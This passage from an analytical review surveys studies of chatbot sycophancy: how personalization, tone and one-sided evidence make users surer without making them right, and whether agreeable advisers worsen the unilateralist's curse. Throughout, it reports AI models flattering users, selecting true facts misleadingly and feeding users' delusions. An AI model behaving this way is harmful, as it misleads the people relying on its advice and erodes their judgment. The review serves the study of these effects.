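Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to elicit agreement. Without personalization, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models.

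Differences that large would greatly change the risk for a group facing the curse. Suppose the adviser echoes its user at one of those rates and is neutral and accurate the rest of the time. In the example with five actors, the chance that someone takes the harmful step would be 11% with the least agreeable model and 37% with the most agreeable one. This conversion is rough, because a reply that fails to challenge a claim isn't always a pure echo, and real users don't usually write messages designed to trap the model.

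### What happens when the adviser knows the user?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied personalization using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American college students sent an average of 90 everyday queries each to a chatbot run by the researchers. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

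The models answered these questions in four conditions: with no background, with a student's past conversations, with a memory profile made from those conversations, and with conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used many more fictional users, 953 in all, and generated 3,298 messages tailored to them. Each message contained a false or otherwise doubtful claim. The models received each message alone, after a one-paragraph profile, or after a conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in various combinations.

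| What the model received first | Study | Change in sycophantic answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Memory profile, with an instruction to personalize | Jain and colleagues | +16 to +45 in three models, no significant change in two |
| The user's past conversations | Jain and colleagues | +2 to +25 in four models, no significant change in one |
| Unrelated conversations | Jain and colleagues | +5 to +15 in three of five models |
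| The user's profile, just before the question | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | +6.97 on average |
| The user's profile, then a long maths and science conversation | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | +2.42 on average |
| A conversation revealing someone's personality, without a profile | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | +1.70 to +2.55 on average |
| A long maths and science conversation | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | −1.45 on average |

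The largest effects come from profiles. Jain and colleagues found that a profile added 45 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's starting rate of 30%, while full conversations added only 12. They suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize mattered more than the information about the user. But information about the user also seems to have its own effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, while a different person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

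The evidence on long conversations is less consistent. Unrelated text made some of the models that Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable, but the maths and science conversation in the other study slightly reduced agreement. Length alone is therefore probably not the cause. Personal content may matter more, since conversations that revealed a personality increased agreement even when they came from a different person.

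By the same rough conversion, a 7-point increase (from 22% to 29%) would raise the chance that at least one of the five actors acts from 24% to 27%, and a 45-point increase (from 30% to 75%) would raise it from 28% to 49%. The 45-point figure comes from short replies to questions about personal conflicts, and it's very unclear whether a government asking about sulfate aerosols would see a similar effect.

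How the user asks may matter more than a profile does. The models in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when a message signalled that the user was not open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when it signalled openness. An optimist who sounds determined may therefore hear fewer objections than one who sounds unsure. On average, the profile increased agreement by almost exactly the same amount whether the stakes were medium or high.

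Neither study tested the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may select and use information differently. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. Jain and colleagues tested one OpenAI model released after that update, GPT 5.1, and found no significant change with either memory profiles or past conversations.

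Custom instructions are another form of personalization, but the evidence on them is indirect. Instructions can make a model more or less agreeable. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted their chatbot to be more sycophantic, its bias towards supporting arguments rose from 29 to 59 points. When Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of the dialogue shown to Claude 2's reward model, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers. A user could therefore make an adviser franker or more flattering, depending on what they ask for.

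### Tone, values and estimates of risk

Personalization affects the unilateralist's curse only if it changes what the actors believe about the action. Suppose two ministers from different countries ask the same adviser about releasing aerosols, and it answers one bluntly and the other tactfully to suit their preferences. If it tells both that there is a 30% chance of severe drought, the difference in tone doesn't make their estimates differ more.

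However, tone and substance are harder to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, 2026, cited in Bhattacharjee and colleagues) found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a developer that only wants a friendlier model may also get one that agrees more with its users.

An adviser can also adapt to a user's values. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely the answers matched their own political views. Access to a student's past conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its answers a quarter to half a point closer to their own views.

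This kind of tailoring can be legitimate, because people who want different things may reasonably prefer different policies. Two ministers with different priorities could reach opposite decisions without either being wrong about the facts.

Adapting estimates of facts and risks to the user, by contrast, preserves the errors behind the curse. If the adviser estimates a 30% chance of drought but tells the enthusiastic minister 15% and the sceptical one 45%, it passes each minister's error back to them. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in older models, which praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. On factual questions, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

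The evidence that personalization has this effect on factual judgments is weaker. Jain and colleagues measured agreement about who was at fault in personal conflicts, which is mostly a moral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an average increase of 7 points, but that average combines factual claims with moral claims and users' beliefs about themselves.

An adviser that adapts to a user's values can also end up adapting its estimates of risk. If it knows a minister cares about farmers, it might explain how cooler summers would protect crops and never mention the danger to rainfall. Everything it says could be true, but the minister would still overestimate the step's value.

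## Does being agreed with make people surer without making them right?

Agreement usually makes people a little surer of their views. When Batista and Griffiths gave people a puzzle with a checkable answer, those who used an ordinary chatbot ended up slightly more confident and nearly always wrong. Gains in confidence are mostly a few points on a 100-point scale. Researchers find much larger gaps when they compare flattery with advice that gives people reasons for doubt, so an agreeable adviser may do harm mainly by failing to raise doubts.

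### How a careful reasoner becomes surer of a guess

Flattery can mislead people who are neither vain nor careless. Batista and Griffiths prove this for an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The reasoner's only mistake is believing the adviser is impartial.

The reasoner starts with some data, d0, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d0). It then tells the adviser one hypothesis, h\*, which it picks at random in proportion to those probabilities. An impartial adviser ignores h\* and replies with an example, d1, from the real process. A sycophantic adviser replies with the kind of example that h\* predicts, drawn from p(d | h\*). Either way, the reasoner updates as if the example were impartial:

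p(h | d0, d1) = p(d1 | h) p(h | d0) / Σ p(d1 | h′) p(h′ | d0)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and gives the probability that the reasoner assigned to seeing d1. The sycophantic adviser produces d1 with the same probability, Σ p(d1 | h\*) p(h\* | d0), because the reasoner names each h\* with probability p(h\* | d0). The average belief after the advice is the updated belief times the probability of d1, summed over all possible examples. In each term the two sums cancel, leaving p(d1 | h) p(h | d0). These terms add up to p(h | d0), the belief the reasoner began with.

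Suppose 100 governments each think there is a 60% chance that releasing sulfate aerosols would do more good than harm. Sixty tell an AI adviser that it would do good, and forty that it would do harm. The adviser answers each with one research finding. If aerosols do good, 80% of findings are favourable, and if they do harm, 20% are. A sycophantic adviser picks each finding as if the government's stated view were true, so it shows a favourable one to 48 of the sixty and 8 of the forty. Those 56 governments are now 86% sure that aerosols do good, while the other 44 put the chance at only 27%, which leaves the average across all 100 at 60%.

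The governments therefore stay divided while growing more certain. If the adviser asked them again, about sixty would still speak for the step and about forty against it, but each would now be at least 73% sure of one answer or the other. After many rounds, about sixty would be practically certain that aerosols do good and about forty that they do harm, whatever the truth is. An impartial adviser would lead all 100 to the truth, because the hypothesis that best predicts the real findings becomes more probable relative to the others as findings accumulate.

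The extra certainty can lead even a cautious actor to go ahead. A government that must be 80% sure before acting would hold back at 60%, but after one flattering reply, 56 of 100 such governments would go ahead. Among five such governments, at least one would go ahead 98% of the time. If the step is really harmful, a single impartial finding would also mislead at least one of the five 67% of the time, but further impartial findings would correct the mistake, while further flattery would not.

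Batista and Griffiths's proof assumes that users name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so forty governments name the answer they think less likely. People may instead always name the answer they think more likely. All 100 governments would then say that aerosols do good, 80 of them would see a favourable finding, and the average belief would rise from 60% to 74%. A group with the opposite leaning would move the other way. Unchanged scatter is therefore a mild case, because the same kind of flattery could push people apart if they consistently voice their leanings.

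### A puzzle with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 online participants, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The chatbot's instructions varied from group to group.

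| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, although their test for discovery rates allowed a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in either direction. About 94% of the default chatbot's users finished with the wrong rule, and as a group they were slightly surer than when they started.

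Most of the 62-point gap in confidence between the default chatbot and the random list arose because people who saw random sequences lost a lot of confidence. They were usually right to, since about 70% of them had not found the rule either. The size of their loss is uncertain, because 16.1% of them gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But the pattern suggests that the default chatbot did harm mainly by not showing people evidence that would have lowered their confidence.

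Random sequences also did better than deliberate contradiction. A participant who guessed "increases by two" might get 2-8-14 from the contradicting chatbot, which rules out that guess but still fits "increases by the same amount each time". A random sequence probably rules out several wrong guesses at once. An adviser may help more by choosing evidence without regard to the user's view than by arguing against it.

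In another group, the chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice the rate with the default chatbot. This complicates the case against agreeable advisers, but with about 100 people in each group, the difference is around six people and could easily be chance. The instructions covered only the praise and left the choice of sequences open, so an adviser can praise people enthusiastically and still give them useful evidence.

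The puzzle is abstract and had no stakes. The chatbot chose every sequence after the first, so it controlled nearly all the evidence. A government has its own scientists, and its critics will volunteer unwelcome findings even if its AI adviser doesn't mention them, so one-sided examples could affect it much less.

### When users know that the adviser flatters

Warning users only partly protected them in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The setup helps explain why. In each round, the user picks an answer with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each of which points to the true answer 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. After each reply, a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. Going from even odds to 99% certainty therefore takes twelve more replies supporting one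 answer than the other.

This chatbot is more sycophantic than the one in Batista and Griffiths's proof. A user who is 60% sure of an answer would expect an impartial chatbot to support it 52% of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, and the user gives that answer 60% of the time. This is more support than the user expects, so beliefs tend to drift away from 50%.

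Chandra and colleagues also checked whether invented facts alone could explain the result. They simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It left some trusting users certain of something false, but a flattering chatbot that made up facts equally often did so significantly more often. Agreement adds to the harm because each reply influences what the user says next, and the chatbot then agrees with that.

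The forewarned user in these simulations knows exactly how the chatbot flatters but starts by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely. If the chatbot always flatters, the user eventually notices, stops learning from it, and ends up about as unsure as they were at the start. If it flatters only occasionally, the user correctly concludes that it is often informative and keeps listening, and some users then reach 99% certainty of the false answer.

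Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot limited to real facts misled forewarned users more often than one that could invent facts, although it misled trusting users less often. They suggest that selective reporting of true facts is harder to detect statistically than invention. An AI adviser to a government would probably cite real studies, so officials who check every citation could still miss what it had left out.

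Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics. A prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even when the judge fully understands the strategy, because the evidence still contains some information and the judge would be wrong to ignore it.

Actual users can behave worse than the ideal one. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues simulated a user with ordinary failings, including confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs. The user begins by asking whether colleagues deliberately left them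 out of a lunch, and the conversation amplifies the suspicion. The simulation can show how such a spiral might work, but not how many people would fall into one.

### Political opinions and personal quarrels

Experiments on real opinions find smaller effects than the simulations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Some participants had short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that validated their views, and others with one that challenged them. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), a control group in the first experiment talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. This makes the experiment unusually useful, because talking about pets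 is close to having no adviser on gun control.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made users' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot lowered certainty and made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the effects of flattery on political opinion come from chatbots that researchers had told to flatter.

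A shift of this size would raise the risk only modestly in the five-actor example. If somebody's attitude starts 30 points from the middle of the scale, moving it 2.68 points further out multiplies their leaning by about 1.09. Applying that factor to five actors with a margin of caution of 1 would raise the chance that somebody takes the harmful step from 10.9% to about 13%. This conversion is rough because an attitude to gun control isn't an estimate of a step's value, and months of use may have a larger effect than one short chat.

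After talking to a validating chatbot, participants were also more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This could matter to the unilateralist's curse in a way that certainty about gun control does not, because someone with an inflated view of their own intelligence may be readier to conclude that everyone who decided against acting was mistaken. Rathje and colleagues didn't test that, and their results had not been peer reviewed as of January 2026.

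Cheng and colleagues found larger effects when the question was whether the user had behaved well. In two experiments with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, as the person a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In a third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants in all three experiments then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

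Compared with the critical replies, the endorsing replies raised people's sense of being right by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts, and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. The effects were smaller in the real conflicts, probably because people already had firm views about them, though participants in that experiment also had a conversation instead of reading a single reply.

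Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to actual behavior than giving a rating is, though it is not the same as sending one.

In these conflicts, flattery made people less willing to act, because acting meant apologising. This fits the idea that an agreeable adviser makes users more committed to whatever they already favour, whether that is acting or holding back.

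### Selected facts or warm words?

The two parts of flattery, warmth and one-sided evidence, seem to have different effects. Rathje and colleagues separated them in their third experiment by having some chatbots validate or challenge users with facts and others do so without facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, the validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging ones did. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied none. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

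Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and humanlike and others neutral and machinelike, while keeping the verdict the same. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making an adviser sound colder without changing its verdicts would therefore be unlikely to make users less sure of themselves.

The replies in Cheng's study could still leave things out, even though they had no body of research to select from. The endorsing replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In the number puzzle, too, the chatbot instructed to confirm guesses used only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it misled people without telling them anything false.

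Telling people that advice came from an AI does not seem to reduce its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants AI-written replies, telling half that another person had written them and half that an AI had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its answers lower, but its endorsement influenced their judgments just as much. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective, and participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people regarded validating chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased.

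An adviser may make users surer without telling them they are right. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to report a friend who has confessed to a crime when an innocent person is under suspicion. The chatbot used a different style for each of a participant's three dilemmas. In one style it praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative, and in another it avoided judgment and stressed that the decision was theirs alone. Confidence rose by 9.0 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot praised the choice and by 8.4 when it avoided judgment. An adviser that tells a minister "this is entirely your decision" may sound modest while withholding the objection the minister most needs to hear.

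### The choice of comparison

How harmful flattery looks depends on what researchers compare it with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that disapproved of what the user had done, rather than with a neutral adviser. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says this chatbot was instructed to be critical. The results therefore combine whatever flattery added to people's confidence with whatever criticism took away. The experiments cannot separate the two effects, though including a group that received no advice could have made this possible.

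A neutral adviser was left out because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. If that happens widely, an adviser would have to object openly to restrain people at all.

Ryu and colleagues also included a neutral style, in which the chatbot set out the advantages and disadvantages of both choices. This too made people surer, by 4.7 points. So about half the rise in confidence with the flattering styles may come from talking a problem through, and flattery adds around four points. The study had only 31 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

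An extra four points of confidence would lead few actors to act. Suppose neutral discussion adds 4.7 points and praise adds 9.0. If a government acts only when it is at least 80% sure that a step is beneficial, the flattery changes its decision only if it starts between 71% and about 75% sure. But one such government out of twenty would be enough for the step to be taken, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

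Frank advice may shift confidence more than extra flattery does. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people talk with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic. The fourth, frank version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it good reason to change. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions, but people who talked to the frank version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified one.

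The unmodified version was already quite agreeable. In a standard test, it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, and the frank version did so 54.8% of the time. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to a factual question, the unmodified version was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the frank version. An optimist who argues back may therefore talk an ordinary adviser out of a correct answer.

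Losing confidence is an improvement only if the person was overconfident. The number puzzle could show such an improvement, because most participants were wrong. In the political and policy discussions, Rathje and colleagues' challenging chatbot made people less sure whatever they believed, so those results can't show that their judgment improved. An adviser like that would also discourage an actor who was right about a beneficial step. Cheng's imagined conflicts provide partial evidence, because they use a forum's verdict as a substitute for the truth.

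Nearly all these measurements are also self-reports of certainty, taken shortly after a single session. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, participants chose a course of action before and after each conversation. They changed it in only 3.2% of sessions, or about three out of 93, but the conversations made them surer of their choices. For most decisions that would hardly matter, but an optimist who already favours the step and is waiting to feel sure enough could go ahead without changing their mind.

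## Do agreeable advisers push people's decisions further apart?

In the largest experiment on the question, agreeable advisers did not push people's decisions further apart on average. An ordinary chatbot that favoured its users' leanings brought the choices of opposing camps about a fifth closer together. A chatbot instructed to be more supportive left the camps roughly where they were without advice. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that agreeable advisers worsen the unilateralist's curse. It is weaker evidence about the most optimistic person in a group, because the experiment compared averages.

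### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists so that they couldn't pick ones likely to produce a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most offered real money, typically a few dollars.

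In each task, participants read a problem, answered two comprehension questions, and said which of two options they were leaning toward. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to the decision, chat with the ordinary chatbot first, or chat with the more supportive one first. Finally, they made their choice and rated how certain they were. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

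Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The supportive one had one extra instruction, to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Participants began with a ready-made message that stated their leaning, and only 14% edited it, so the chatbot nearly always had the information it needed to give an answer that would please them. The roughly 10,000 conversations lasted three minutes on average.

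To measure polarization, Conlon and Schwardmann labelled one direction in each task "up" and the other "down". They subtracted the average choice of people who had leaned down from the average choice of people who had leaned up, and expressed the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More supportive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
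| Shift in choices among people who leaned up | – | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Shift in choices among people who leaned down | – | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.028 | 0.812 | 0.995 |

With the ordinary chatbot, the two groups moved towards each other by about the same amount, narrowing the gap by 0.216 standard deviations. The supportive chatbot's effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the result was statistically clear in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The gap clearly widened in one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks and that standard, one or two such results would turn up by chance.

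Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do to the gap. Most (82.3%) predicted that it would widen. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and extra sycophancy worked against the narrowing. Only six researchers predicted both results. The fourth premise of the argument about the curse, that scatter survives or grows, rests on much the same intuition as the researchers' forecasts.

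The headline figure should be somewhat smaller, however. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or defecting. Someone who leans towards one of two options can only switch to the other, so anything that unsettles people will look like depolarization. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how sure people were that the "up" option was best, the gap narrowed by 0.141 instead of 0.216. About a third of the effect therefore depends on the scoring of those three tasks, though the rest is still unlikely to be due to chance.

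The average also combines different results from the two models. With GPT-5.2, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26, while the supportive one widened it by 0.05, which could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.17 and the supportive one by 0.12. One extra sentence of instructions thus eliminated the benefit with GPT-5.2, the newer model, but only about a third of the benefit with GPT-4o. Perhaps a model that follows instructions more closely gives better advice by default and more one-sided advice on request, but two models are too few to establish that.

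### Why did the gap narrow?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. More than a third of the considerations it raised didn't support the user's leaning. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons to go the other way, so hearing those reasons may affect them more than hearing further support. People may also discount praise they expect from a chatbot, or listen more willingly to an objection that comes with some praise.

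In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for many tedious counting jobs at 25 cents each. The ordinary chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money, but warned that repetitive work feels longer than people expect. When the participant mentioned that there was no backing out, it recommended choosing a number they were confident they could finish. They signed up for 10 of a possible 20. Another participant was leaning towards few jobs. The supportive chatbot called this sensible and told them to trust their instinct, and they signed up for four.

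On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, with errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. The gap narrowed more on tasks where participants had got a comprehension question wrong (by 0.36, compared with 0.19 elsewhere). That difference might be chance, but we would expect it if the chatbot helped by clearing up misunderstandings. A government that has studied aerosols for years would have fewer misunderstandings, so it might gain less from the information but be just as susceptible to flattery.

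Conlon and Schwardmann consider several other explanations. The more supportive chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, which is evidence against the idea that flattery backfires. If people had noticed the flattery and recoiled from the view it supported, the more supportive chatbot should have narrowed the gap more. People also became more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that the chats merely added random noise to their choices. Noise would tend to pull extreme choices inwards, but it would also have made people less accurate.

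Two findings weigh against a third explanation, that people had longer to think. The gap did not narrow more in tasks where people took longer, and the content of the conversations clearly made a difference. But we can't fully rule out thinking time as a contributor, because no group spent three minutes reflecting alone or chatting about something else. Extra time could have brought people's decisions closer together in both chat conditions, with stronger flattery cancelling the benefit in one of them.

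The share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than how flattering the chatbot was or how much it agreed. This fits the political experiments Hedrih describes, where one-sided facts did the most to make attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's supportive chatbot may have failed to widen the gap in choices because 23% of the considerations it raised were against the user's side.

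Increasing the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% removed nearly all of the depolarization. A straight line through those two results reaches zero at about 80%, and beyond that point the adviser would drive people apart. At 100%, where the adviser never mentions a counter-argument, the line implies a gap about 0.24 standard deviations wider than with no advice. The relationship may not stay linear that far out, but it would be unwise to assume that an adviser more one-sided than the one in the experiment would be harmless.

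### Surer of their own side

After talking to either chatbot, people became more certain that the best choice was close to the one they had made.

| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More supportive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

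The evidence that the supportive chatbot made people more overconfident than the other chatbot did is thin. It raised certainty more and reduced errors less, but in the tasks with correct answers, both differences could be due to chance. The difference in certainty is clear only in the tasks without correct answers, where it is impossible to tell whether the extra certainty was justified.

Another question in the experiment is more directly relevant to the curse. After most choices, participants said how sure they were that the right choice was above a fixed threshold, which was $1.50 in the task about the stranger. The ordinary chatbot didn't push the two groups' answers apart, but the supportive one widened the gap between them by 0.12 standard deviations. People's choices stayed about where they would have been without advice, but each group grew surer that its own side was right.

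Such a change could matter to an actor that keeps a margin of caution. But the shift among people who leaned up was only 0.07 standard deviations, so few actors would cross their threshold because of one such chat.

Participants also guessed what others had chosen, with a small bonus for accuracy. Without a chat, people who leaned up expected more of the others to choose "up" than people who leaned down did, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this difference by 0.07 or 0.11, depending on the analysis, probably by raising points that had persuaded other people. The supportive chatbot left it essentially unchanged. An optimistic actor who assumes that others share its view has no reason to suspect that it is unusually optimistic.

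### From the average gap to the highest estimate

A group's average estimate can fall while its highest estimate rises. Suppose five governments lean towards a step, each rating it at +0.2, but none will act on an estimate below +0.5. After consulting an adviser, four of them drop to −0.3 and one rises to +0.8. Their average falls from +0.2 to −0.08, which would count as movement away from their leaning under Conlon and Schwardmann's measure. Yet the government at +0.8 now goes ahead, when none would have before consulting the adviser.

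How much this matters depends on how widely choices vary within each camp. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report that variation or the highest choices. They acknowledge in a footnote that if most people lean the same way, the gap between camps can shrink while polarization in the whole population grows, and vice versa.

The ordinary chatbot shrank the gap between the camps by 21%. The model with five actors gives a rough range for how this could change the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step, which starts at 57.8%. If the chatbot shrank every difference between people by 21%, the chance would drop to about 42%. But the gap between camps accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in choices, assuming that half the people lean each way. If only that gap shrank, the total spread in choices would fall by 5%, and the chance would be about 55%. If the spread within each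 camp also grew by more than about 6.5%, the chance would rise above 57.8%.

These conversions treat choices as estimates of a common value, but many of the choices were matters of taste. The seven tasks with a correct answer are closest to the curse, because people disagree on them only when someone is mistaken. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 and reduced the average error. That is encouraging, but a few large errors can remain even when the average falls.

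Several tasks resembled appraising a risky venture. Participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, predicted the value of a stock-market investment after three years, and forecast a company's earnings. The gap did not clearly widen in any of these tasks. In the five financial tasks combined, people who leaned up moved down by 0.17 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot and by 0.19 after talking to the supportive one, while people who leaned down barely moved.

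Leaning up meant investing more in one of these tasks and forecasting larger gains in another, so both chatbots may have made some people less enthusiastic. This is only weak evidence, because in a third task leaning up meant expecting a higher tax bill.

In the moral tasks, by contrast, the supportive chatbot pushed people who leaned up, which usually meant giving or cooperating more, a further 0.14 standard deviations in that direction. This may be a chance finding, since a few of so many comparisons will look significant by chance, and the overall gap in moral tasks did not clearly widen. It still deserves a follow-up, because the actors in the unilateralist's curse mean well and may feel about a bold step the way these participants felt about generosity.

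### Larger sums and longer use

A second experiment shows how much individuals can differ even when the average doesn't change. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged them outright.

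Although the averages were similar, one person who talked to the AI cut their planned donation by £96 and another by £73. Three people who talked to another person also changed theirs by more than £50, two downwards and one upwards. It is unclear whether the advice caused these reversals, but in a group where any one member can act alone, a few large changes could matter more than the average. The experiment can't show whether advice polarized donations, because people in the group without advice never stated a leaning.

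The study also allows a rough estimate of how much an adviser shifts its advice toward the user's view. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 average from human advisers. If the typical user had £26 to £30 in mind, the AI was giving the user's view a weight of 85% to 90%, which corresponds to s in the extended model. The estimate is rough because the AI named an amount in only 64% of conversations. Some of the shift was also reasonable, because how much to give is partly up to the giver.

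In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the stakes were a few dollars and the chatbot kept no memory between tasks. The effect on the gap was similar in the first five tasks (0.18) and the last five (0.24), and people who used AI at least weekly moved together more than people who used it less. Neither result suggests that exposure makes people more vulnerable. But making ten unrelated decisions in about an hour is very different from spending months discussing one plan with an adviser that has access to the plan's history. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy might have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved, as it would be for a minister who has publicly championed a programme.

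Longer studies have measured outcomes other than whether people's decisions move further apart. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI was 0.37 points lower than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood explained more of this difference than any increase in certainty did. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study, so at least some effects of sycophancy outlast a single chat. It is unknown whether people's decisions would drift apart over the same period.

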